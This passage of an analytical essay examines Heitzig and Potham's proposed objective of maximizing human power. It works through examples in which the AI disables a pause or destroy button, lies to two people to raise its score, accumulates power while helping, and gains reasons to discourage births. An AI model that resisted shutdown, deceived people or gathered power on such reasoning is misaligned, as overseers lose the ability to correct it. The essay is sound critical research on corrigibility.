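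In their numerical example, a person has 100 units of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, and the AI allows pausing if the chance of it is below about 1 in 11. This calculation treats bits as if they were a count of options. Under the objective itself, with ξ and η both equal to 1, the penalty doubles with every bit a person loses. If the AI's help is worth *d* bits and the person would pause it for a share *p* of the time, it leaves the button working when

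*p* × (2^*d* − 1) < 1

This leaves out the AI's discount, which hardly changes the result. An AI that doubles a person's options (*d* = 1) always allows pausing. If it gives them eight times as many options, it allows pausing only if it expects to be paused less than a seventh of the time. This limit falls as the AI's estimate of its own usefulness rises. At a difference of 10 bits, as in the example, the limit is about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 11.

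The AI disables the destroy button more readily than the pause button. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the person never pauses the AI, an AI that doubles the person's options disables the destroy button when the chance that the person presses it in any one step exceeds about 0.17 per cent. Even an AI that gave no help would disable it above 0.5 per cent, because pressing it also ends the person's ability to choose whether to use either button.

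Heitzig and Potham describe the AI as corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. They also list its occasional refusal to be paused or destroyed among the "maybe less desirable" effects, but argue that such effects occur only when they raise people's combined power as the objective measures it. This argument is least convincing when people most need to stop the AI. Someone who wants to destroy an AI may have noticed that it misjudges what is good for them, and the AI would use the same mistaken judgement to decide whether to let them destroy it.

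### Sharing, self-harm, power and lies

Aversion to inequality doesn't always lead to equal shares, because the objective compares people's power, not their possessions. If each unit of a resource gives the same number of bits of power, the AI splits the resource evenly. But suppose the whole resource gives a person 1 bit, while half of it gives only a quarter of a bit. At ξ = 1, the AI then gives everything to one person, because P is −0.58 that way and −0.75 if it splits the resource.

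In the self-harm example, an AI decides whether to give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. Without the pill, the person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals, and having it adds at most one more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others.

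The same AI may gather power for itself as a by-product of helping. In one example, a robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls one part of the world. Only the robot can read the labels on most of the switches in every box. It hands over the switches the person can use and moves on to the next box without spending time on the others. If each box holds two switches the person can read and three they can't, after ten boxes the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. The robot will also flip the switches the person can't read if the next box won't open until someone does.

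The robot in this example can't explain the other switches because it can't talk. A real assistant often could explain them, but the objective has no term for the AI's own power, so the growing gap between the AI's power and people's wouldn't lower the score. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether such a gap is a problem if people are also gaining power.

Some of the unreadable switches might destroy the world, and a soft maximiser would occasionally flip one by mistake. If the share of such switches grew from box to box, a robot that foresaw its own mistakes would eventually stop opening boxes. A softer robot would stop sooner, but it would also be more likely to open another box by accident. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it were more error-prone than it is.

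In one example of manipulation, two people can each give way or push ahead. If both give way, each has a 75 per cent chance of attaining their goal. If only one pushes, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 33 per cent chance. If both push, each has a 17 per cent chance. When people correctly predict each other, one pushes and the other gives way. If the AI tells each of them that the other will push, both give way. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises P from −3.32 to −1.83, so an AI maximizing P lies to both.

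The lie raises the average chance of success from 67 to 75 per cent, and Heitzig and Potham think this might justify it. But it makes one person worse off, and it may not work for long, because each person will see that the other gave way and would do better by pushing next time. Heitzig and Potham's proposed penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour would discourage this particular lie.

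### Two people and one seat

Adding up individual options can count things that people can't have at the same time. Suppose two passengers share a compartment with one free seat. A measure that assumes the other passenger stands gives each of them two options, sitting or standing, which is 1 bit. Adding these gives 2 bits, or four combinations, but only three are possible because the passengers can't both sit.

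Capability-based power corrects part of this error because it averages over what other people might be trying to do. Suppose each of the two passengers is equally likely to want to sit or stand, and they toss a coin if both want the seat. A passenger who wants to sit then succeeds 75 per cent of the time. At ζ = 2, each passenger has log₂(0.75² + 1²) = 0.64 bits of power. With 100 passengers and one seat, the chance that a passenger who wants the seat gets it falls to 2 per cent, and the seat adds almost nothing to anyone's power.

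The same averaging shows when sharing is better than dividing. If the robot in the ten-room building opens every room to both people, but each room holds only one person, each of them gets the room they want 95 per cent of the time. P is then 2.17, compared with 1.32 when each person has a separate set of five rooms.

The average can still be misleading because it is based on possible goals instead of actual ones. At the end of a working day, both passengers probably want to sit, and each succeeds only half the time. The AI would still use 75 per cent and underestimate the value of a second seat. People's goals may also depend on each other. Two friends who want to sit together both fail whenever there is only one seat, and a list of each person's separate goals would leave out that shared one.

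In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the possibility of measuring every group's power to attain collective goals. If the two passengers cooperate, they can bring about three combinations with one seat (1.58 bits) and four with two seats (2 bits). But ten people can form 1,023 groups, and fifty can form more than a thousand trillion. Heitzig and Potham don't develop this version, and they leave for later the question of how people affect one another's power.

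### Who counts?

P depends on which people the formula includes. Two people with five rooms each have a P of 1.32. Adding a third person with five rooms lowers P to 0.74, although nobody has lost anything. Adding someone with a thousand rooms would also lower P slightly, because every finite amount of power adds something to the sum. If the formula included each newborn, the AI would have a reason to discourage births, however good the children's prospects were.

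This follows from disempowerment focus. If only a person with unlimited power leaves P unchanged, everyone else has to lower it. A designer could avoid the problem by dividing the sum by the number of people. This changes nothing while the population stays the same, but the AI could then raise P by removing people with little power from the list.

The same question arises when people die. In the building with the 9–1 split, P is −0.15. If the person with one room dies and the AI drops them from the list, P rises to 3.17. So that such a death doesn't raise P, the AI has to keep dead people on the list and count them as having no power. But this gives the AI a stronger reason to discourage births, because everyone who is born eventually dies.

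The length of the future causes a similar problem. Each step adds to the sum in T, so a future with fewer steps scores better. Unlike the copilot that earned bits for every step in the air, an AI with this objective has a reason to end the modelled future early. A designer can prevent this by making every future equally long. Heitzig and Potham do so in their button example, where a person who destroys the robot goes on living forever.

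Someone also has to decide which beings to count. The objective counts only humans, and one of its axioms requires the AI to prefer power sooner rather than later. With a discount of 0.99 per step and one step per day, power a year from now has less than 3 per cent of the weight of power today. Heitzig, however, says in a forum profile that his own moral circle includes aliens that can enjoy or suffer life, and that he values the future as much as the present. Heitzig and Potham expect the approach to face the same difficulties as welfare theory about population and who counts as human.

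Comparing people also requires similar lists of goals. Heitzig and Potham argue that their measure avoids "utility monsters", people whose enormous gains would outweigh everyone else's needs, because capability for any one goal can't exceed 1. But the number of goals on a person's list has no such limit. Suppose two people can each enter four rooms, and one person's list divides every room into eight spots. That person appears to have 5 bits, while the other has 2. At ξ = 1 their term in the sum is 1/32, against 1/4 for the other person, so the AI treats them as powerful and gives their losses less weight. Empowerment would be no better, since someone with Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' board of useless switches scores 9 bits.

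### How much testing the proposal has had

The 2025 version includes one simulation. A person in a small gridworld wants to reach a square behind a locked door, and a robot that doesn't know the person's goal can fetch the key. Every open square counts as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to pick up the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

The experiment shows that a program can learn from the objective in a small world. It doesn't show whether the objective is fair, because there was only one person, so ξ could not affect how the AI trades one person's power against another's. The paper also reports no comparison with simpler objectives, and an assistant that maximised empowerment would probably have fetched the key too. The 2026 paper contains no new simulation and leaves further tests to a follow-up.

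Heitzig and Potham answer many of the difficulties by pointing out that designers can adjust the seven parameters, which include separate discounts for the person and the AI. However, an adjustment that reduces one problem can worsen another. Raising ξ protects the weakest person more, but it also lets the AI take more from everyone else for a small gain to that person. When ξη is above 1, raising ξ also makes the AI less tolerant of a pause button whenever its help is worth more than 1 bit.

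They also call for people outside the project to attack ("red-team") the whole approach, including the world model and the list of goals as well as the formula. They consider tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments crucial too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have since examined the individual measure, but Heitzig is a co-author, and their model contains only one human.
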